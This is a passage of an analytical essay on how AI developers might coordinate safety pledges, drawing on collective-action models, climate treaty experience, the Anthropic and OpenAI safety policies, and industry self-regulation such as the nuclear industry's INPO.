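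A pledge among AI developers can get most of its value from the first firms to join or from the last. Suppose the six developers consider promising to publish the tests they use to detect dangerous abilities in their models. Once one firm has published a good test, all six can use it, so a fifth firm's test for the same danger adds little. They also consider sharing a register of users caught trying to misuse a model. If only two firms use the register, a banned user can still try the other four, so most of its value comes when the last few firms join. In the invented numbers below, joining either pledge costs a firm 5.

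| Firm to join | Value added for each of the six by published tests | Value added for each of the six by a shared register |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 |
| Fifth | 1 | 7 |
| Sixth | 1 | 11 |

Two firms will publish their tests, but a third would give up 5 to gain 3, so it leaves the work to the others. No firm will start the register, although each of the six would gain 20 if all joined. The critical mass for the register is four firms, because if four somehow join, the fifth gives up 5 to gain 7 and the sixth gains 11, so both join without persuasion.

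One large developer could supply it by paying the joining costs of the first four members, including its own. It would spend 20 and receive 25 once the last two joined at their own expense. Oliver and colleagues call this indirect production, because the large firm gains mostly from what its contribution leads others to do. They illustrate it with a homeowner, Jones, who will lose $30,000 if the local school closes. Putting $10,000 into a legal fund raises the chance of saving the school by only 1.56 percentage points, worth $468 to him. But if his $10,000 prompts his neighbours to give the other $90,000 needed to win, he comes out $20,000 ahead. To work this out, Jones must know how his neighbours will react, and Oliver and colleagues concede that real people rarely have that information.

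When small contributions achieve almost nothing at first, wealth can matter more than enthusiasm. In simulations, a rich person with a modest interest in the goal often found it worthwhile to contribute when a poor person with a stronger interest did not, because the rich person could give enough to get past that stage.

A pledge like the published tests can attract fewer members because enthusiasts go first. Suppose developer A values the tests three times as much as the others do. If A publishes first, only one ordinary firm will follow. If two ordinary firms publish first, A will still gain 9 by going third, so the pledge gets three members instead of two. Oliver and colleagues found that having the most interested people contribute first reduced the total by as much as 20–30% compared with the reverse order. But A's interest is usually obvious, so the others can wait for it to act. Donors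 sometimes avoid this problem by promising to match smaller gifts, which makes less interested people give first.

Many real production functions combine the two shapes, so early contributions achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and the last ones add little. Oliver and colleagues expect collective action to then be hard to start, grow quickly once started, and stop short of the maximum, because the people who care most have already contributed by the time returns fall. A pledge that gains signatories rapidly but stalls before the last few firms sign would fit this pattern.

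The theory leaves out the rivalry between firms, and it was designed for much larger groups of neighbours and activists. In a second article, *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell argue that when a shared good costs about the same however many people enjoy it, larger groups are more likely to act because they are more likely to contain a few very interested and well-resourced members. An industry with only six leading developers is less likely to contain such a member, although all six are rich.

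### Do firms follow their competitors?

It is hard to show that one company's promise causes another's. Firms in the same industry face the same customers, news and laws, so they may act alike without influencing one another. Corporate net zero targets, which are promises to eliminate or balance out greenhouse gas emissions by around 2050, are an example. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, count 70 such promises among 1,972 large companies in 2019 and 1,236, or 63%, in 2024. Companies may have been following one another, but during those years governments also adopted net zero targets and major investors backed corporate ones. This shared pressure could have produced the same rise even if no company had paid attention to its competitors.

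In *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Cao, Liang and Zhan use close shareholder votes to test whether one company's commitment affects its competitors. Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals about social responsibility, such as cutting emissions. A company where a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49.9%, so chance largely decides which of them adopts it. If competitors of the company that narrowly passed the proposal then behave differently from competitors of the one that narrowly rejected it, the vote is the likely cause.

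The study covers more than 3,000 competitors of the voting companies from 1997 to 2011. Competitors of companies where a proposal narrowly passed had social responsibility ratings 0.16 points higher the following year than competitors of companies where one narrowly failed, a moderate effect equal to 30% of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger between companies with more similar products and did not appear among companies that weren't peers. Competitors tended to improve in the same area that the proposal covered, usually by adding voluntary programmes rather than correcting the problems that had lowered their ratings.

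Why the competitors followed is less clear. In their working paper, Cao and colleagues report that competitors' share prices fell around the time a proposal passed, and take this as a sign that many copied the change without considering whether it would be profitable. The published version of *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* reports that shares fell most at companies that would have the most trouble catching up, and interprets the copying as a strategic response to competition. The difference matters for recruiting signatories, because a firm that copies out of habit may follow any prominent rival, while one that copies to protect its sales will follow only if it believes customers or investors care.

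This is good evidence that a company's conduct can influence its competitors, but it doesn't show that one company's signing leads others to sign. The study measures ratings, not pledges, and the first company acted because its shareholders voted for a change, not because its managers volunteered. The rating also combines many small practices, most of which cost far less than delaying a product when competitors are about to release theirs.

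### A committed quarter

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) is a popular source for the claim that a determined minority can bring everyone else along. The experiment randomly assigned 194 people recruited online to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group were paired at random, and both people in a pair saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on a single name.

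The researchers then planted people who always used a different name. In the five groups where the planted people made up less than 25% of the total, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where they made up between 25% and 31%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted person made the difference between failure and success.

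A quarter can be enough because people react to recent experience. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, each person remembers roughly the last dozen rounds and picks the name that seems most likely to match. Someone who happens to meet several planted people in a short time may switch, which makes the new name more common for everyone else. The longer people's memories are, the higher the tipping point. Centola and colleagues emphasise that 25% is not a universal figure.

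The experiment's result carries over especially badly to pledges that are costly to keep. The new name was as good as the old one, and once most of the group used it, anyone who refused to switch lost money. A developer that can free ride has the opposite incentive, so even five committed firms out of six, or 83%, would not win over the last one. The people planted in the group also kept using their name however much it cost them, whereas a company's directors have to answer to investors if a pledge loses money. The participants were anonymous and equally influential, while the developers are few, know one another and differ greatly in size.

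The result fits better where firms mainly want to match one another, for instance when choosing a common format for reporting accidents. Even there, a group can get stuck with an old norm. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) examines groups whose members gradually came to prefer a different norm but faced a penalty for breaking with the existing one. In 96% of the groups, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and norms that had become harmful persisted.

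### Whom to ask first

An organiser can begin with the firm most willing to sign, the largest firm, or the one that others imitate. The most willing firm is the easiest to recruit, but it may have been about to sign anyway, and its signature may do little to persuade others. Andreoni and colleagues found that people who started a change tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more than others did, and a cautious company may not follow an unusually bold one.

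Persuading a reluctant firm can bring in more signatories than persuading a willing one. Suppose six firms have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The last will never join unprompted, because it has only five competitors. If the organiser persuades one of the firms with a threshold of 2, the pledge grows to five members and stops. If the organiser instead persuades the most reluctant firm, it and the firm with a threshold of 0 make two members, so both firms with a threshold of 2 join, and the remaining two follow, bringing the total to six. The second plan is better only if the organiser can persuade the reluctant firm, which may demand a weaker text in return.

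The largest firm is often a good choice to sign first, for its practical contribution as well as its reputation. It brings more coverage than any other firm and may be able to pay early costs, such as those of the shared register. But if the early contributions are the most valuable, the organiser may do better to leave the largest firm until last, as with developer A and the published tests.

Imitation can matter more than size. Granovetter considers a man who will riot once half the crowd has joined. Of 100 people, 48 are rioting, so he would not join based on a simple count. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. To him it looks as if 63 out of 120 are rioting, or 52.5%, so he joins. The pledge with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stops at one member if every firm counts equally, but reaches all six if the two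 firms with a threshold of 2 give the first signatory double weight. Cao and colleagues' results suggest looking for that signatory among the companies whose products are closest to those of the undecided firms.

Such ties can also hurt a pledge. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd where everyone would otherwise have rioted, the most common outcome was a single rioter. People whose friends are not rioting perceive the riot as smaller than it is. Similarly, an undecided developer that watches only one rival may ignore several other firms' signatures if that rival hesitates.

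### One announcement or several

Announcing each signature as it arrives gives every undecided firm the latest count. This works well if the thresholds form an unbroken sequence, as in the industry with thresholds from 0 to 5. If there is a gap, the first firm to sign is left as the only public signatory, and a long wait for the next signature may convince the others that the pledge has failed. Firms tempted to free ride pose another risk, according to Barrett's analysis, because those asked early can refuse and leave the last few to sign.

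A joint announcement can bridge a gap in the thresholds. With thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the organiser could keep the first signature private until a second firm agreed, then publish both. The remaining four would follow. The same method works in an industry where every threshold is 1, if two firms are willing to announce together. But it takes private negotiation, and each firm has to trust that the others won't withdraw at the last moment. It also takes longer, because the group has to wait for its slowest member.

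The two methods can be combined, as in the Paris Call. None of its ten companies had to sign alone, and companies outside the group could still respond to the number that had signed.

### A small club or a broad agreement

A more demanding pledge usually raises thresholds, because a firm that would accept a small cost once two competitors have signed may wait for four before accepting a large one. Suppose six firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a modest pledge, so all of them sign. If a new clause raises every threshold except the first by one, only the first firm signs. Organisers therefore often have to choose between starting with a strict pledge that few firms sign and a weaker one that many sign.

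Climate policy has had the same debate for decades, and political scientist David Victor's *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) argues for starting small. Negotiations among nearly 200 countries tend to produce what the least willing will accept. A few large emitters can bargain over detailed promises that depend on what each of the others does, and their agreement would still cover most of the pollution. Other countries can join later, much as they joined the world trading system after a smaller group had written its rules.

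In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus adds a penalty for staying out. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on imports from all non-members. In his model, the only coalitions that are stable without penalties cut emissions very little, which matches the pessimistic results described earlier. With small tariffs, a large coalition that makes deep cuts can be stable.

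Supporters of broad agreements reply that a club's rules may suit its founders but put off countries it later needs. Polluting industries can also move to countries outside the club. If every country joins a weak agreement first, they start to report their emissions, meet regularly and hear complaints about their performance, and can tighten their promises later. The Paris Agreement of 2015 takes this approach. Nearly every country joined and chose its own target, and each is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years.

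The net zero targets offer some evidence on what happens when weak commitments spread widely. Dietz and Hastreiter compared companies before and after they adopted a target with similar companies that had not adopted one. They found little sign of large or immediate cuts in emissions; their estimates were mostly of small reductions, and too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some demanding management practices did improve, often beginning shortly before the company announced its target, and companies that already managed climate issues well were more likely to adopt one. So the targets had some substance, but much of the difference between companies with and without them existed before they were adopted. Since most targets are for 2050, it is too early to tell from a few years of data whether companies will meet them.

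The case for a small club is weaker for competing firms than in Nordhaus's model, because companies can't impose tariffs. A club of developers could give outsiders a reason to join by reserving some benefits for members, such as access to shared testing tools. If the burden of the promise outweighs those benefits, the club will stay small. It may still be worth having if its founders account for most of the industry's activity and each new member adds less than the last. For a pledge like the register of banned users, which gains most of its value when the last firms join, the case for a broad agreement with modest terms is stronger, provided the terms still require every member to use the register.

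## Pledges that bind only if others join

The first developer to sign a safety pledge bears the cost of its precautions alone. In the six-firm example, each signatory's compliance costs it 10 and gives every firm 4, so a lone signatory ends up with −6, or with −66 if rivalry is strong. A conditional pledge binds a firm only if named firms or enough others join, so no signatory can be left complying alone.

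Suppose the pledge takes effect only when all six firms have signed. If A signs and another firm refuses, A has no obligation and gets 0, the same as if it had never signed. If all the others sign too, A gets 14 instead of 0. Signing therefore never leaves A worse off, and the same holds for every other firm, so this pledge can reach all six, whereas an unconditional version stops at three. The condition also removes the gain from free riding. A firm that stays out while five others are bound by an unconditional pledge gets 20, but here the other five aren't bound unless it signs, so staying out gets it 0.

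A firm that expects two others to refuse has no particular reason to sign, because its signature would change nothing, but signing would not hurt it either.

### A veto for every firm

The drawback is that any one firm can block the other five, as it can when rivalry is strong. A firm whose costs are too high will refuse to join, and one with ordinary costs can hold out for a weaker pledge.

Signatures on a conditional pledge are also less informative. A firm that is sure another required firm will refuse can sign and get credit for public spirit without having to carry out the pledge. If a pledge needs six signatures and has five, all five signers may want it to take effect, or several may have signed because they expect the sixth firm to refuse.

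The firms also have to believe that nobody will rewrite the condition. If F refuses, the other five would get 10 each by going ahead without it, and F would get 20. F may therefore refuse in the hope of a new draft that needs only five signatures. E can then do the same, and the pledge can shrink back to three members. Barrett's objection to threats that nobody would carry out also applies here. Strong rivalry makes signing first more dangerous, but it also makes a pledge that needs everyone more credible, because the other five would lose by going ahead without F.

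### Lower bars

Treaty drafters often avoid giving every party a veto by using a minimum participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect once a stated number or share of parties has joined. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) report in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that almost all international environmental treaties have such a clause. One of their examples is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55% of 1990 emissions. With both thresholds, neither a few large emitters nor many small ones could bring the treaty into force alone. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries, but they had to represent two thirds of the consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

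A large party can still have a veto under such a clause. The United States, which had produced about 36% of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, abandoned the treaty in 2001. Russia had produced about 17%, so the remaining countries couldn't reach the required 55% without it. The treaty came into force only after Russia ratified it in 2004.

If a pledge can take effect without full membership, firms again compete to stay out. In the six-firm example, if four signatures are enough, each of the four members gets 6 and each of the two outsiders gets 16. Every firm therefore wants the pledge to succeed while it remains outside. In *Not It*, McEvoy named this problem after what children shout to avoid an unwanted role in a game. He found that people hurried to opt out more often when free riding paid more.

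Six firms that decide at the same moment, without talking first, can easily fall short of the four signatures the pledge needs. A firm gains 6 by signing if exactly three others sign, because it completes the group. It loses 6 by signing if four or five others do, because the pledge would have taken effect anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when each firm signs with a probability of about 60%. At least four firms then sign only about 55% of the time, even though the lower threshold was meant to make the pledge easier to launch, and a firm gets just under 6 on average. Firms that negotiate first should do better, though they will still argue about who can stay out.

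The firms may choose a better bar if they settle it before anybody knows who will be outside. McEvoy and colleagues assume that each player thinks it is as likely as any other to end up as a member. With k members in the six-firm example, a firm then expects

(k/6)(4k − 10) + ((6 − k)/6)(4k) = 7k/3

This comes to 7 for a threshold of three, 9.3 for four and 14 for six, so every firm votes for six. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice use a similar model in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* to explain why countries that expect to be tempted to free ride still agree to a minimum participation clause. In their model, the clause can also sustain a coalition of only some countries.

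### Refunds, rewards and matching

An assurance contract applies the same idea to money. Each person pledges a sum towards a shared good and gets it back if the total falls short of the cost. In 1989 the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed that, under this rule, contributions will exactly cover the cost whenever the good is worth providing. Their result assumes that people know how much the good is worth to one another and reason in a particular, fairly demanding way. Crowdfunding sites that return the money when a project misses its target use the same rule. A developer can't get back months of delay, so the duties in a safety pledge must not start until enough firms have signed.

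In 1998, Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which pays signatories if the target is missed. An organiser might promise 1 to each signatory if fewer than six firms sign. If any other firm refuses, A now gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing. If all the others sign, A gets 14 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing is better in both cases, so A no longer has to guess what the others will do. If every firm reasons this way, all six sign and the organiser pays nothing.

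The organiser needs enough money to interest some of the world's richest companies, and it owes 5 if a single firm refuses. A firm that is certain the pledge will fail could also sign just to collect the payment. The reward also does not settle which firms get to stay out when the pledge can take effect without all of them. If four signatures are enough and A expects four others to sign, A gets 16 by refusing and only 10 by signing.

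Under a matching commitment, how much a firm must do depends on what the others pledge, but whether its promise takes effect does not. In *Price carbon — I will if you will* (2015), David MacKay and colleagues argued that countries should negotiate a binding common carbon price instead of each choosing its own target. In the six-firm example, each developer could name the share of the full precautions it would accept, and all six would then carry out the lowest share anyone named. A firm that named half instead of the whole would save 5 in costs but lose 12 in benefits, because the other five would halve their precautions too. If each firm set its own target, the same cut would save the firm 5 in costs and lose it only 2 in benefits.

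The least willing firm still determines the outcome, now by choosing how much every firm does. If F's full costs were 25, it would name a share of zero and no firm would do anything.

### Would people join?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people readily accept conditional agreements when everyone joins, and often reject them when someone free rides. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let 88 participants form binding agreements in groups of four, while another 76 played without that option.

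In each round, a player had 20 points to keep or put into a common fund. Each point in the fund earned every player 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. Players first announced whether they would join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The willing players then learned how many of them there were, and the organisation formed only if all of them confirmed. Its members shared a fee of 2 points. Each group played 20 rounds together.

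| Willing players | Agreements confirmed, lower return | Agreements confirmed, higher return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

With the higher return, three members would each have finished a round with about 38 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The fourth player would have finished with 59 without contributing. The three members rejected the agreement more than 60% of the time. Groups formed an organisation 43% of the time with the lower return and 61% with the higher one, and most of these organisations included all four players. Despite the many rejections, the option to form an organisation raised contributions overall.

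Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections largely to a dislike of unequal results. But the same four people met for 20 rounds, so three players could also have rejected an agreement so that the fourth would learn to join next time. Organisations with all four players became more common in later rounds, which fits either explanation. As a parallel outside the laboratory, Kosfeld and colleagues cite Australia's environment minister, who said when the United States left the Kyoto Protocol that he didn't think the treaty would succeed without the Americans.

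McEvoy and colleagues ran an experiment in which players voted on how many members a coalition needed for its pledges to bind, then decided whether to join. When the group did best with everyone contributing, coalitions formed most of the time and usually included everyone. In other trials, contributions beyond those of half the group added nothing, so the group did best if half contributed and half free rode. Coalitions formed in just over half of these trials. The efficient half-sized coalition appeared in only 23% of them, while a full coalition, which wasted half its members' contributions, appeared in 18%. Even when a group had voted for the efficient minimum, it formed the half-sized coalition only about half the time.

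Their explanation uses a number α for how much a player dislikes being worse off than others. Applied to the six-firm example, a member of a group of m feels as if it gets

4m − 10 − 2α(6 − m)

With three members this is 2 − 6α, so a player rejects the group if α is above one third. Boards may not resent free riders as people in an experiment do, but a rivalry loss takes the same form in a member's payoff, since it also grows with the number of outsiders. A board could therefore reject a three-firm pledge for commercial reasons alone.

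These experiments test whether people agree to be bound, so they provide little evidence about whether firms would comply. Participants who joined an organisation in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment had to contribute everything, whereas a developer that signs a pledge can still choose to break it at any time.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Sometimes the condition is a physical fact rather than a term of the pledge. If every firm knows that a disaster will happen unless at least four of them take a precaution, and three have done so, the fourth has a strong incentive to act. If the disaster would cost each firm 50 and the precaution costs 10, the fourth firm saves 40 by taking it.

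A firm's reason to act can disappear if nobody knows how many firms are needed. If the number is equally likely to be anything from one to six, each extra precaution lowers the chance of disaster by a sixth. That reduction is worth about 8.3 to the firm taking the precaution, but the precaution costs it 10. No firm acts, so the disaster is certain, although all six could have prevented it for 10 each.

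Experiments on climate negotiations show the same pattern. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg asked groups to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation survived when players didn't know how large the loss would be, but collapsed when they didn't know how much they had to contribute to avoid it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several such experiments. Groups usually avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but catastrophe was almost inevitable when the threshold was uncertain. People still cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

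AI developers are closer to the uncertain case, because nobody knows how much caution from how many firms would be enough. A written condition can help by setting a clear threshold when the real one is unknown. If the precaution becomes binding only when all six firms sign, A's signature can bring in five other precautions along with its own, and together they are worth 50 to A. The firms would still have to agree on what the precaution should be, which is harder when nobody can show how much is needed.

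### The conditions AI developers have written

Anthropic once had a nearly unconditional pledge. It wrote in its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

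Anthropic replaced this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic will do more.

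OpenAI's main condition, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concerns when it may do less. The framework covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as the death of thousands of people. OpenAI ranks the dangerous capabilities it tracks as High or Critical. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Condition | What the company would do | Effect on a coalition |
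|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | Delay work until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Helps one start, but allows Anthropic to leave once its lead is gone |
| All competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying work until it can | Helps complete one |
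| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Helps cheap measures spread |
| A rival of OpenAI releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Possibly lower its own safeguards, within limits | Allows a partial exit |

Anthropic defines a highly capable model as roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research itself. The condition about its lead is unusual because it depends on its rivals' progress rather than their caution. A company far ahead can easily keep the promise because it has time to wait, but in a close race the promise may never apply.

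The condition about all competitors resembles a pledge that needs every signature, except that the list of firms is open, so one careless newcomer with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from the duty. The condition about a single better safeguard has a much lower threshold, since one competitor is enough to trigger it, but it also requires much less. The two conditions illustrate the choice between a deep commitment that binds only if every firm joins and a shallow one that can spread from firm to firm.

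Anthropic kept all three conditions in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. It also said it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. This makes clear that Anthropic may pause for other reasons, but doesn't oblige it to.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause that focused on a line from the company's summary, "we may adjust our requirements". The full text is stricter. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that a rival has released such a system, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim that it is. These limits stop OpenAI from lowering its protections to the level of the least careful developer.

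The conditions on OpenAI's clause would be less reassuring if every developer had the same clause. One careless release could allow all the others to lower their safeguards to just above those of the firm responsible. Each might correctly judge that its own change made little difference, even though the changes together raised the risk considerably. OpenAI's internal advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's conduct can therefore affect that decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

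In June 2026 Anthropic went beyond its policy and discussed a joint halt. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the company wrote that it expected to halt or slow its own work if its leading rivals "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a condition helps a coalition form. But Anthropic only predicted its own behaviour and did not promise it. It also did not say which rivals, or how many, would have to pause, so a competitor can't tell whether its own pause would be the one that brings Anthropic in.

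### Waiting for one another

Critics argue that such clauses let every firm wait for the others. If each of six developers pledges to adopt strong safeguards only after the other five have, none has to go first, and all six can keep their pledges without ever adopting the safeguards.

One firm's switch to a conditional promise can keep every firm from signing. In the earlier industry with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, all six firms sign, each signature prompting the next. If the firm with a threshold of 0 waits for the other five instead, none do. It is unknown whether Anthropic's old pledge could have started such a chain, because no one has shown that any competitor was ready to follow it into a pause.

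This objection is strong against conditions that depend on what others have already done, but much weaker against conditions that depend on what they have signed. In an assurance contract, nobody has to act first, because each firm's signature counts towards the required number and all the firms' duties begin at the same time. Anthropic's condition about its competitors lacks this advantage because it refers to safety arguments they can already make. If competition law allowed it, six developers could fix the problem by each leaving a signed copy of the same text with a neutral body, to take effect when the sixth copy arrived.

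Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose another way to avoid the waiting. As Felstead describes their proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on that model and notify the others, which would then pause work on similar models. The developers would have agreed to this in advance, so the pause would not depend on one firm's willingness to go first.

The main defence of conditional clauses is that a firm would break an unconditional promise once keeping it became burdensome. Anthropic's old pledge may have caused problems even before that point. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, reports Anthropic's argument that the pledge gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. On that argument,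 a promise that is too burdensome to keep can distort the measurements that are supposed to activate it.

Conditional promises don't remove this temptation. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and whether its competitors' safety arguments are strong. It admits it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies and will have to use its best judgement. A company that doesn't want to delay can conclude that its lead is too small or the evidence about its rivals too weak, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

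Anthropic's change of policy is only modest evidence that unconditional promises fail, because the company gave up its pledge in anticipation of pressure. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. Supporters can say that this was more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break. Critics can reply that a pledge withdrawn before it was tested was never worth much to the competitors who might have relied on it.

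In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter that unconditionally asked all AI labs to pause certain training for six months. It collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow, though the labs may simply not have wanted to pause. A version that took effect only if every leading lab signed would have helped to separate these explanations. A lab that wanted a joint pause but feared being the only one to stop could have signed it at little risk, so a refusal would have been much harder to blame on competition.

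## What brings in the reluctant firms

Conditional terms help a firm that wants a pledge but fears being its only member. They do less for a firm whose costs are too high. In the six-firm example, a developer with a cost of 25 instead of 10 gets −1 if all six join, and 20 if it stays out while the other five comply. It would therefore sign only if refusing carried a penalty of more than 21. But if the pledge binds only when all six have signed, refusing gets the firm 0, so a penalty of just over 1 is enough. A conditional pledge can therefore work with much weaker outside pressure.

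Governments, customers, lenders, insurers and employees can all press reluctant firms to join, and an accident at a competitor can have a similar effect. The effect of this pressure depends largely on whether the harm from refusing falls on the holdout alone or on the whole industry.

### A law that a pledge can prevent

A government can tell an industry to meet a target voluntarily or face a law. Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled such a bargain between a regulator and a single polluter in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. In their model, how much the polluter agrees to clean up depends on its bargaining power and on how likely a law would be without a deal. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) reached a similar conclusion about whole industries. In their model, companies cut pollution just enough that campaigners no longer find a law worth fighting for. The resulting pledge can require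 smaller cuts than the law would have.

The threat also creates a new way to free ride, because if some firms do enough to prevent the law, the others escape it too. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. Cutting emissions by x units costs a firm x². The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will otherwise tax both firms 4 per unit emitted. If both firms volunteer, they cut 2 units each, but a lone volunteer must cut all 4.

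| | Firm 2 volunteers | Firm 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 volunteers** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm 1 refuses** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If firm 2 refuses, firm 1 does better by making the whole cut itself than by paying the tax, but if firm 2 volunteers, firm 1 does best by doing nothing. One firm therefore makes the whole cut while the other earns 100. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern in larger industries, where the voluntary programme meets its target but usually only some firms take part.

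These figures assume that both firms believe the threat. If they think the tax will follow a failure with probability p, each expects to earn 100 − 36p when neither volunteers. Volunteering alone earns 84, which is better only if p is above about 44%. In a second version, the regulator wants total emissions of 12 units. A lone volunteer would then earn 36, the same as under the tax, so the slightest doubt about the tax stops both firms from acting. A government therefore needs a more credible threat to get a deep commitment than a shallow one.

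The threat would work better if it applied only to firms that refused. If the regulator taxed only non-members, each firm would earn 96 by volunteering and 64 by refusing, whatever the other did, so both would volunteer.

Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that several scholars expect voluntary programmes to work best under a strong threat of regulation. American electric utilities faced a weak one. Political opposition blocked federal and state rules on toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency left the problem to a voluntary plan from the utilities' own group. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cites this case as a warning against self-policing without a regulator. The dam failure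 doesn't prove that a law would have prevented it, but the utilities had little to fear if their plan proved inadequate.

### When one firm's accident hurts its rivals

Firms share a reputation when the public can't tell which of them are careful. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry responded with a safety programme called Responsible Care. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 study of American chemical companies, Barnett and King found that an accident at one firm harmed the others more after Bhopal than before it, and that this harm fell again after the industry set up the programme.

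A shared reputation gives firms a reason to want a pledge, but doesn't necessarily bring in the holdouts. In the six-firm example, a shared reputation raises b, the benefit each firm gets from another's compliance. If b rises from 4 to 6, two members are enough to make the pledge worthwhile, so the stable coalition shrinks from three firms to two. The other four share the better reputation while the members bear the cost. Every firm complies only when b exceeds the compliance cost of 10.

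Firms that share a reputation have a reason to spend money on improving one another. A member that loses business whenever a careless competitor has an accident may pay for inspections of that competitor or lend it staff.

### Pressure on one firm at a time

Customers can penalise a particular holdout by buying elsewhere, lenders by refusing loans, insurers by raising premiums and employees by leaving. Each penalty makes staying out less attractive without harming members or letting other outsiders free-ride.

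Customers, lenders, insurers and employees don't all know the same things about a company. Most customers see only the finished product. Lenders and insurers can make an inspection a condition of doing business. Employees often know which precautions their company skips, but they may lose their jobs or shares if they complain.

Customers can also punish a firm for being careful. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, and nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging them to resist. The Pentagon, a large customer, increased what a firm could lose to its rivals by holding back.

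### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organisation directly responsible for operating or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member ever since. When the Deepwater Horizon commission examined INPO in 2010, all 26 nuclear utilities were members, with 104 reactors at 66 sites.

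INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, and the rest are on loan from the industry, some for up to two years and others for a single inspection. Those on loan for a single inspection can't come from the utility being inspected. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing its report. It examines how people work as well as whether the equipment functions, and it watches operators handle simulated emergencies.

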